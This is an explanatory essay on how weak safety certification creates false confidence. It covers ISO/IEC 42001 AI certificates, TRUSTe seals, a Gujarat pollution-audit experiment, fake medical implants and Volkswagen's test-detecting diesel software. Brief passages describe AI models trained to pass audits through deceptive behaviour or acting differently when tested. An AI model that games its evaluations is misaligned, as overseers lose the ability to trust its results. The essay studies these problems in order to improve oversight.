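# Safety certification for AI: what makes it reliable and how weak certification creates false confidence

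## What a safety certificate claims, and when a weak one does harm

Safety certification is a procedure in which a body other than the buyer compares a product, or the organisation behind it, with a written standard and issues a document recording the result. Aircraft, electrical appliances, medical devices and some websites have certificates, and since 2023 companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to acquire them. The practice exists because makers usually know more about their products than buyers do. A passenger cannot read an aircraft's flight software, and a hospital that licenses an AI system cannot see how the developer trained it. A certificate lets the buyer rely on someone else's examination.

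Buyers usually cannot see how thoroughly a product was examined before it was certified. One seal may be based on months of adversarial testing, and another that looks just like it on a form the applicant filled in. If people trust both equally, the weaker seal leads them to feel safer and take less care without making them any safer. Critics call this kind of check "theatre".

### The parts of a certification regime

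A certification regime consists of a standard, a test, a certifier, a certificate and consequences for failing. Several bodies usually share the work. A committee of engineers, a regulator or the industry itself writes the standard, and a certifier decides whether a product or organisation meets it. The certifier may do its own testing or rely on an auditor, who checks an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, or, in the case of AI, an evaluator, who tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. The applicant usually pays for all this, and researchers ran an experiment in Gujarat to measure how that affects auditors' honesty. When a product fails, the maker, the shops or a government has to act.

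Buyers who doubt a certifier can ask who accredited it. Accreditation is a higher body's approval of a certifier, and how strict it should be is a matter of judgement. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a series of posts from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, recommends standards high enough to ensure that certifiers are competent and impartial but low enough to admit newcomers with better methods. The series also treats removing poor certifiers as part of a healthy regime. Without the power to remove them, a regime has no remedy when a certifier starts passing every applicant.

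A fault in one part of a certification scheme can make the others ineffective. A demanding standard achieves little if the certifier takes the applicant's word for everything, and even careful testing is of little use when a product that fails stays on sale.

### Products and procedures

Some certificates state that a product, such as a kettle model with a particular wiring design, passed certain tests. Others cover how a company manages itself. For these, an auditor checks whether the company has procedures for finding and dealing with risks, and whether its staff follow them.

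The best-known AI certificate is of the management kind. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva. Anda Bologa, writing in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic all hold certificates. Some of these cover only parts of a company's AI operations, so customers need to check the scope. A certificate means only that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI. Bologa notes that it does not guarantee accurate answers from OpenAI's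 ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Anthropic's Claude.

The regime around ISO/IEC 42001 has most of the parts described above. ISO writes the standards and leaves inspection to private certifiers. ISO (2025) set requirements for those certifiers in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general rules for certifying management systems. In January 2026 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI), the first certifier accredited under the UKAS scheme. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* web page, BSI also sells the standard, training in it and a pre-audit assessment. BSI therefore earns money from the same applicants at several stages before it has to judge them, though this doesn't prove that its audits are lax. The regime is weakest in how it handles failure. Because the standard is voluntary, a company that fails the audit may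 go on selling its models without the certificate.

Management certificates have some advantages over product certificates. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that an auditor of AI has to examine the process as well as the product, because some faults leave no trace in the finished model. Someone who tampers with the training data, for example, can plant a weakness that no inspection of the model will reveal. Regulators of medicines and nuclear plants oversee the whole design process for similar reasons. Management certificates also last longer because they are less specific. According to *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains*, the more detailed a certification is, the sooner it may expire, and a test of one model version reveals little about the next. But a management certificate creates false confidence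 when a customer reads "this company has a procedure for assessing risk" as "this model is safe", since a company can follow its procedure faithfully, record a serious risk, judge it acceptable and ship the product.

### Three features that should matter

Certificates vary widely in how well they are supported. Three features plausibly explain the difference, whether the certificate covers a product or a company.

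One is adversarial testing: testing by people who are trying to make the product, or the claim about it, fail. An examiner who only confirms that a product works in the expected conditions will miss the faults that appear in other conditions, and a maker who knows the test in advance can prepare for exactly that test. (Even a hostile examiner may miss a failure that is rare enough.)

Standards should also change with the evidence. A test that once caught most dangerous products can become less effective when the products change or their makers learn to pass it. A regime can therefore set an update trigger, an event or date that forces a revision of the standard or a review of the certificate. It can also attach validity conditions, which are stated facts that must stay true for the certificate to remain valid, such as "the maker has not altered the control software since the test".

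Stop authority is the power to keep a product out of use, or remove it from use, against its maker's wishes. Without it, the maker can ignore a failed test.

### When a certificate does more harm than none

A little arithmetic shows how these features bear on harm. Suppose that nobody certifies anything, and count the harm that unsafe products do in that situation as 1. Now introduce a certificate. A share q of the unsafe products passes the test; q is the false-pass rate. People trust the seal, so the use of a passed product grows by a factor m. The remaining unsafe products, a share of 1 − q, fail, but a share s of their former use continues anyway, because the maker goes on selling them or because customers never hear of the result. If harm rises in proportion to use, then

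harm relative to no certification = q·m + (1 − q)·s

and any value above 1 means that people would have been safer without the certificate. With m = 2, so that a seal doubles the use of a product, four combinations come out as follows.

| False-pass rate (q) | Use that continues after a fail (s) | Harm from passed products | Harm from failed products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
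| 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual scheme. In the third row, a good test catches nine in ten unsafe products, yet total harm rises by a tenth. This happens because the nine that fail are used as much as before, while the one that passes gets twice as many customers.

Setting the total equal to 1 gives the highest false-pass rate at which a certificate breaks even: q = (1 − s)/(m − s). If m = 2 and a fail removes the product entirely, the test can miss up to half of the unsafe products before it does net harm. If half the former use survives a fail, the limit drops to a third. If all of it survives, the limit is zero, and any test that misses some unsafe products does harm as long as its seal attracts users. The limit also drops as the seal attracts more use. If a seal multiplies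 use by five, the test can miss only a fifth of the unsafe products, even with full stop authority. Adversarial testing, updating and stop authority matter because the first lowers q, the second keeps q from rising again, and the third lowers s.

The formula leaves out two large effects. It counts no benefits from wider use, although a seal that persuades people to adopt a safe and useful product helps them. It also holds the number of unsafe products fixed, although makers may improve their products in order to pass. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds in a theoretical model that a certifier strengthens sellers' incentive to provide quality, though they still provide less than they would if buyers were fully informed. This effect could be large enough to reverse the formula's result. In the third row, makers would need to repair only one unsafe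 product in eleven to bring the total back to 1. In the first row they would need to repair three in eight, and it is hard to see why they would, since four unsafe products in five pass as they are. The essay *Beware safety-washing* similarly argues that a company that exaggerates its concern for safety has less reason to do the safety work once the label has won over customers.

A weak certificate does serious harm only if people also trust it too much. Imagine 1,000 products of which 300 are unsafe, and a test that passes 95% of the safe ones, or 665. With a lax test (q = 0.8), 240 unsafe products also pass, so a product with the seal is unsafe with probability 240/905, or 26.5%. With a strict test (q = 0.1), only 30 unsafe products pass, and the probability falls to 4.3%. A buyer who believes the certifier applies the strict test when it actually applies the lax one will underestimate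 the danger about sixfold. A buyer who had never heard of the seal and assumed the average risk of 30% would be much closer to the truth. Well-informed buyers would hardly increase their use of a product because of a lax seal, so m would stay near 1 and the certificate would do little damage.

### Who applies for a weak seal

In the calculation, every product takes the test. But when certification is voluntary, an easy test may appeal most to makers with something to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) looked for it among websites that displayed the seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy in the United States.

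TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mostly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints from users and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

To check how the sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs on offer, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most visited. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. About 0.38%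 of untrustworthy sites held the seal, against 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones, so a rational visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing this one.

Edelman repeated the analysis for sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, because TRUSTe's members may have run more elaborate sites, with more places where an automated test could detect a problem. The association shrank by about half but remained statistically significant. It also held when he adjusted for traffic and for the type of web address.

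TRUSTe objected to SiteAdvisor as the measure, calling it a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards distrust, as TRUSTe itself erred towards trust. Of four offending sites that Edelman had named, TRUSTe said that two had left the programme and that a third was on its customer list through a database error and had never held the seal. It confirmed that it certified the fourth. Some of this is fair. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a site could fail SiteAdvisor's test without breaking TRUSTe's rules, which set no limit on how much email a site could send. But this also means that visitors who took the seal as a sign of decent business practice were relying on something the rules did not cover.

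BBBOnLine, a stricter rival privacy seal, did better. It was run by the Better Business Bureau, a network of American business-standards organisations, and required applicants to join a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. The comparison is fragile because it rests on so few bad sites, and the advantage was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. The bureau was also slow to grant the seal, which was rare, with 631 certificates in all, and closed it to new applicants soon afterwards.

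Edelman suggests that firms still pay for a seal that ought to count against them because some users learn slowly, so the good reputation of the earliest members protects those who join later. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but the share was 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct, so the trend is approximate.) The seal evidently still had commercial value, since hundreds of firms renewed it every year, and Edelman cites earlier research in which online merchants with seals charged higher prices without losing customers. His data show which sites held the seal but not how much extra use it brought to the untrustworthy ones, so the study leaves open how much damage it did.

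### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Economic theory gives a reason to expect low standards like TRUSTe's. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that can discover the quality of goods and then decides how much to disclose. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

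A certifier can earn more from a vague seal than from an informative one. Suppose three sellers own goods worth 20, 50 and 80 to buyers, and buyers assume that any good without a seal is worth 20. If the certifier gives all three the same seal, buyers will pay the average, 50, for each. Every seller is then willing to pay 30 for the seal, and the certifier collects 90. If the certifier instead publishes each good's exact value, the sellers gain 0, 30 and 60 from certification, so a single fixed fee can raise at most 60. The vague seal earns more because sellers are paying to avoid the suspicion that their good is the worst, and the certifier can charge all three for that.

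After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers proposed that credit rating agencies charge a flat fee in advance, to remove the reward for generous ratings. In the model in Pollrich and Strausz's *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (2023), a certifier limited to flat fees earns as much as before but discloses less. The model leaves out dishonest grading, the problem the proposals were meant to address, so it shows a drawback of flat fees but not whether that drawback outweighs their benefits.

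Competition is one possible remedy. Lizzeri finds that rival certifiers can bring about full disclosure. The British *Six lessons* series raises the opposite concern, a race to the bottom in which certifiers compete by handing out certificates more freely. Which outcome occurs probably depends largely on whether buyers can tell certifiers apart. A good maker has a reason to choose the strictest certifier when buyers know how strict each one is, but every maker has a reason to choose the cheapest when all seals look alike.

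Even a certifier that wants only to inform the public may have good reason to report just a pass or fail. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) finds that such a certifier should withhold detail when certification is voluntary, because more firms then apply and the public learns more overall. A middling firm will not pay to have the world learn that it scored 55 out of 100, but it may pay for a seal that it shares with better firms. In the paper's simplest case, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, pass-fail grading informs the public better than exact scores once applying costs a firm more than about 0.31 on the same scale. Real environmental labels are consistent with this. Only 5 of the 174 voluntary labels that Harbaugh and Rasmusen could classify gave exact or finely divided grades, whereas all 5 mandatory labels, which did not need to attract applicants, gave such grades.

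It is doubtful that this defence extends far into safety certification. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier measures quality perfectly and that strengths can offset weaknesses on a single scale. They acknowledge that their model does not suit cases where one fault, such as a hazardous chemical, is enough to fail a product, as it is in many safety tests.

### Can a poor AI audit do harm?

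Manheim and colleagues write that current approaches to auditing AI "are not just insufficient, but can be actively harmful". One reason they give is that AI changes quickly. They think a standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023, because both the underlying models and the ways of using them had changed. A company that still complied with that standard would have been presenting evidence about an outdated version of its product.

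Their more distinctive argument is about developers who use audits while building a model. An internal team runs the audit, finds a dangerous behaviour, trains the model until the behaviour disappears from the test, and reruns the audit, which the model now passes. The team may have removed the danger, or it may have taught the model to do well on that particular audit, possibly through deceptive behaviour. An outsider who sees only the final pass cannot tell which. Manheim and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, where an accountant who finds a material misstatement has to report it even if the firm then corrects the figure, since a firm that misled its auditor once may have done so elsewhere. They want AI auditors to report safety failures in the same way, including those the developer fixed before release, arguing that an audit nobody can fail does not serve its purpose.

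Voluntary frameworks and industry-run testing networks can also do political harm. They can give an impression of responsibility while keeping regulators and the public out, which makes it easier to put off binding rules.

As a remedy, Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, modelled on the boards that maintain accounting standards. It would be a permanent body with members from industry, government and the public, and would issue guidance that it revises as systems change, rather than a fixed list of tests. Their proposals on enforcement are in tension. They say an audit should establish facts and leave requirements to regulators, but they also want standards groups to define tests that a model must pass, with development or release halted if it fails. Someone would need the authority to order that halt, and they do not settle who. A board would also not by itself prevent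 industry from capturing the process, as they admit. They argue from analogy and from known weaknesses of AI testing, and report no case in which a poor audit led to measured harm. Their argument gives good reasons to think such harm is possible, but they do not estimate how common it is.

Still, some argue on practical grounds that a weak scheme can be the first step to a strong one. Strict certification needs trained auditors, agreed methods, access to companies and an official body to oversee them, all of which take time to develop. Even a crude test sometimes exposes a problem alarming enough to make legislators act. Lawmakers who would reject a demanding regime may also agree to tighten one that already exists. Sceptics reply that the existing scheme becomes an excuse not to add more rules.

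The disagreement is largely about timing. Four years of the lax scheme in the first row of the table, at 1.6 times the ordinary harm, add 2.4 years' worth of ordinary harm. Three years of the strict scheme in the last row, at 0.2 times, save the same amount. So the lax scheme reduces total harm if it brings the strict one forward by more than three years. If the strict scheme would have arrived on the same date without it, the lax scheme adds the full 2.4 years' worth of harm, and if it delays the strict scheme, it adds more. This calculation also treats harms in different years as interchangeable, which they are not if one of them is an irreversible disaster.

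When m is 1, the formula's value can never exceed 1, however good or bad the test is. Auditors can therefore start by practising on real products, publishing the faults they find and refining their methods, as long as nobody issues a seal that encourages extra trust before the test is good enough to justify it.

History offers some support to each side. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, naming those of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. By Edelman's account, the companies behind TRUSTe had wanted to avoid such regulation. TRUSTe's membership later became less trustworthy, and BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, closed to new members. *Six lessons* reports that scandals have helped bring about structural reform in sustainability certification, though it advises acting on AI before scandals occur. ISO/IEC 42001 has so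 far developed in steps, as the optimists would hope: a standard in 2023, rules for its certifiers in 2025 and the first British accreditation in 2026. Those steps all concerned management systems and their auditors, and none added a test of an AI model.

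## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on applicants for their income have a reason to go easy on them. The effect is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know what an honest audit would have found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which a second team measured factories' pollution again, giving the economists a check on the audits. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories.

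### The old audits

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and the boiler gases, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

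The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. An honest firm would have lost money on each audit and probably lost customers too, since a plant could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

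Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the Board gave the reports only a cursory review. Factory owners even asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the Board did not act on them, but they lost. The old system therefore probably created little false confidence within the industry. Its main harm was that a regulator with real powers lacked the information to use them well.

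### What the researchers changed

In 2009 the researchers put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones, choosing at random. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges never audited plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
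- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The researchers did not warn the auditors about these checks or pass the results to the Board, so the checks could show what auditors reported when they expected nobody to look. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed a report.

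### Why the reports bunched below the limit

The figures for dust from factory boilers were especially suspicious. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The second team found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

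The second team's readings were spread widely on both sides of the limit, so the cluster just under it came from the auditors' reports and not from the boilers. The cluster alone wouldn't have proved fraud. Cleaning costs money, so a factory might reduce its dust to just below 150 and stop there, or the industry might have persuaded the government to set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. In both cases, the second team would have found the same cluster.

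Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors preferred this band because a narrow pass draws less attention than a very clean result. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits stated, apparently because auditors entered a safe figure by default instead of paying to document a low one. The old audits therefore concealed which plants were cleanest as well as which were dirtiest. A regulator can search its own files for such clusters at almost no cost, but it needs some fresh measurements to rule out innocent explanations.

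### More honest reports and less pollution

The table compares the auditors' readings with the second team's for all eight air and water pollutants in the study.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the second team | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap (violations reported as compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
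| Gap as a share of true violations | 65% | 14% |

The gap shrank by 81%. The last row is a rough estimate of the false-pass rate, q, for single readings. It is a net figure, so false alarms cancel out missed violations, and auditors reported slightly too many violations for air under the new rules. For water alone, q fell from about 59% to 24%. Auditors evidently still invented some readings, since 39% of their dust reports under the new rules were in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the second team's readings.

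In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. A given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. Better auditors joining the reformed scheme can't explain this difference, because it appeared within the same firms, which already knew how to measure pollution and now had a reason to do it.

Factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely in water pollution. One measure of water pollution is biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that waste consumes in a river. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would still leave the average plant at about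 five times the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Part of the estimated fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations and other samples from them also showed very high pollution.

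The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the Board was most likely to punish. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. The Board already had the authority to stop plants from operating, and the reform gave it the evidence it had lacked.

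Each year, under both sets of rules, between a quarter and a third of the plants filed no audit report, even though the law provides for closure. There are signs that under the old rules these included especially dirty plants, whose pollution the audits therefore couldn't expose.

### Which of the changes worked

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, so they introduced the changes together and cannot tell how much each one contributed.

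Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling slowly during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more truthful, but it started everywhere at once, so something else that changed that season could be responsible. The evidence that re-checking helped is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected re-checks.

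The higher fee alone probably did little. The researchers estimated that taking real readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while average pay rose by only 21,000 rupees. An auditor who didn't fear being caught would have made more money by continuing to invent readings.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally re-checks their work. Random assignment removes that benefit, but it achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for laboratory tests. An auditor who is paid centrally can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the result. A reformer who adopts only one part, such as having a state assign auditors to AI companies, as some propose, cannot count on getting the same results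 as Gujarat.

Re-checking was also unusually easy in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same pipe with the same equipment and expect similar numbers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields such as finance, where they have to learn a client's affairs before they can judge them. AI evaluators will probably need that time too, and two competent teams testing the same model may honestly disagree. The researchers add that their results cover only two years and that re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

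### More inspections achieved less

During the audit reform, the same researchers and the Board also tested the effect of more government inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at some plants, with the extra visits required to be random, raised compliance only slightly. The pollution results above come only from plants outside this second experiment.

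Most of the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants. When the Board chose where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the ones the Board chose. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections targeted by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on the researchers' model of how the Board chooses plants, but the experiment directly measured the weak effect of the extra visits.

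Randomness thus helped in the audit reform but did little in the inspections. An auditor who cannot predict which readings will be re-checked has to be careful with all of them. An inspector looking for the worst polluters does better by following suspicions, if they are well founded. The Board's suspicions were only partly well founded, as Duflo and colleagues conclude that it had poor information about pollution. Honest audits are one way to improve monitoring, which they conclude would reduce emissions.

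### Auditors of supplier factories

Similar pressures seem to operate in the private audits that brands use to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers (figures from Hugill, Short and Toffel's 2021 summary). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, when its members had less training or experience, and when all of them were men.

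The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, but these auditors were not assigned at random. A shorter list of violations on a second visit could mean that the auditors had become friendly with the managers, or that the factory had fixed the faults found on the first visit. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier version of the research, attributes the shorter list to laxity. If that is right, a scheme should keep experienced auditors but send them to different factories. The finding on training adds something that the Gujarat reform did not test, since even honest auditors can miss violations they do not know how to recognize.

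### Submitting a product that ought to fail

Another way to test a certifier is to give it a product whose faults are already known. The Gujarat paper mentions a theoretical version, a contract in which an employer secretly changes what the observer is monitoring and checks whether the observer reports the change. Journalists have tried something similar on European medical device certifiers.

In the European Union, a hip replacement or other implant needs a CE mark before it goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, a government agency, assesses such devices itself. The EU delegates the task to certifiers called notified bodies, as Cohen (2012) explains in *Notified bodies*. Many of them are private companies, and a manufacturer can ask several for price quotes.

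In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* newspaper invented an all-metal hip modelled on an implant that had been recalled worldwide for safety reasons. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), undercover reporters took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. The application disclosed that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, but Medindia, a health news site, reports that the hip passed review anyway.

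Second-hand accounts describe some of the replies. The law firm Searcy Denney writes that only four of the 14 raised concerns about the implant. A Czech certifier told the reporters that it was on their side, not the patients'. The reporters also sent a full application, with payment, to Slovakia. Mesh Medical Device News Desk quotes the *BMJ*'s Deborah Cohen as saying that many certifiers advertised themselves as cheap and fast. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes her visit to an office in Seoul that offered certification for the European market. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* adds that some certifiers offered advice on presenting goods made elsewhere as locally manufactured.

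A Dutch television journalist, Jet Schouten, later tried an even cruder fake. Her team bought a bag of mandarins, cut up the net and presented it as a mesh implant for women with prolapse, she recalls in *Meet the Investigators*, an interview series from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Carl Heneghan, a professor at Oxford, wrote the supporting report. According to the Wisbech Standard, a British local newspaper, officials at the certifier TÜV Austria examined the report on hidden camera and said they foresaw "no problem" with a CE mark. The test took place in 2015, according to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?*, and became widely known in 2018 through the Implant Files, an international investigation of medical devices that grew out of it.

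TÜV Austria never certified the net. The favourable remark was made in a meeting, and a later stage of the review might have stopped the net. SNITEM, the French device manufacturers' association, has objected strongly to the story and, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, counted it among claims close to fake news. The fake hip is better evidence because it went to many certifiers and its application disclosed the danger. But a certifier that raises no concerns while quoting a price might still raise them during a full assessment, so we can't infer a false-pass rate of 71% from the ten of 14 certifiers that raised none.

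An accreditation body could measure that rate properly by sending disguised bad products through the whole process, mixed with sound ones so that a certifier could not succeed by rejecting everything. It would need many bad products, because a certifier that caught ten in a row could still be passing as many as 26% of them, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take about 60 catches without a miss. The same method could work for AI evaluators, using models with planted dangerous behaviours, but it would only measure how well they find the kinds of faults that people thought to plant.

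## Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognised the test

Volkswagen obtained government certificates for about 590,000 diesel cars it sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that cleaned up their exhaust during tests. A modern car is harder to check than a factory in Gujarat, because the car's computer controls its exhaust and can clean it up for the length of a test. The factory discharged the same waste whoever sampled it, so a second team could expose a false report.

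### How a car earned its certificate

The US Clean Air Act forbids makers to sell a new car without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The US Department of Justice's 2017 plea agreement with Volkswagen describes the procedure. For each model year, the maker applied in writing, enclosing results from the published federal tests and a description of every device that could adjust the emission controls. The EPA would not certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens those controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The law made a few exceptions, such as for devices that protect the vehicle from damage. The agency therefore relied on makers to disclose software that would have disqualified their cars.

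In the test, the car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place, and follows a speed prescribed for each second. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the main American cycle, FTP-75, which imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres, at an average of 34 km/h. Because the cycle is fixed and public, any laboratory can repeat it and every maker faces the same one, but makers also know exactly what their software should detect.

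General Motors had exploited a gap between emissions tests and ordinary driving long before Volkswagen. Laboratories used to test cars with the air conditioning off, and from 1991 to 1995 some Cadillacs switched to a richer fuel mixture whenever the driver turned it on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

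### How the software worked

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), and many ways of reducing NOx produce more soot or use more fuel. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but raises soot. A NOx trap, a catalyst that stores the gas, fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must burn extra fuel to clear it. The soot collects in a filter, which by the New York attorney general's account would have lasted only 50,000 miles in a Volkswagen, although the rules required 120,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers realised they could not meet the new American NOx limit with a car that enough people would buy, and decided to meet it only during tests.

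Contag and colleagues reconstructed the software from the engine computer's program and from technical documents that car tuners traded online. Its makers called it the "acoustic condition", and it worked by elimination:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits, as they nearly always were. It then put the car in test mode, with the emission controls working properly.
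2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. It held several stored profiles, most of them fitted to known test cycles, each with an upper and a lower bound on distance at every moment. Once the car went outside a profile's bounds, the software ruled that profile out for the rest of the trip.
3. When it had ruled out every profile, it switched the car to road mode and cut back the controls.

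A driver who covered 18 kilometres of motorway in ten minutes, for instance, could not be following FTP-75, which takes half an hour to cover that distance. Test mode also ended once the engine had run for long enough, whatever the route.

Successive versions of the software held more profiles, up to ten. Some of the later profiles were loose, and one matched ten different test cycles, so ordinary driving could easily match it too. The programmers added a steering check for these loose profiles. A car on rollers doesn't need to be steered, so the software ruled the profile out if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from centre for a second.

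Starting in test mode was the cautious choice for Volkswagen, because any mistake would make a car too clean on the road rather than too dirty in the laboratory. But around 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining them. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and activated the steering check to make tests easier to recognise. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars that customers already owned, and told owners and regulators that it would improve durability and emissions.

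Volkswagen may not have written any of this code. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, created the defeat device and that Volkswagen enabled it by choosing the settings. They also found strong evidence that Bosch created a simpler, timer-based device that Fiat Chrysler enabled in its Fiat 500X. Their automated search flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions of the engine software. One car model may have had many versions, so the share of cars affected could be different.

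For cars with this software, the false-pass rate q was 1, so a pass was no evidence that a car was clean on the road. Repeating the test or measuring more precisely would not have helped. Evaluators face the same problem with AI models that behave differently when they are being tested.

### Three cars on Californian roads

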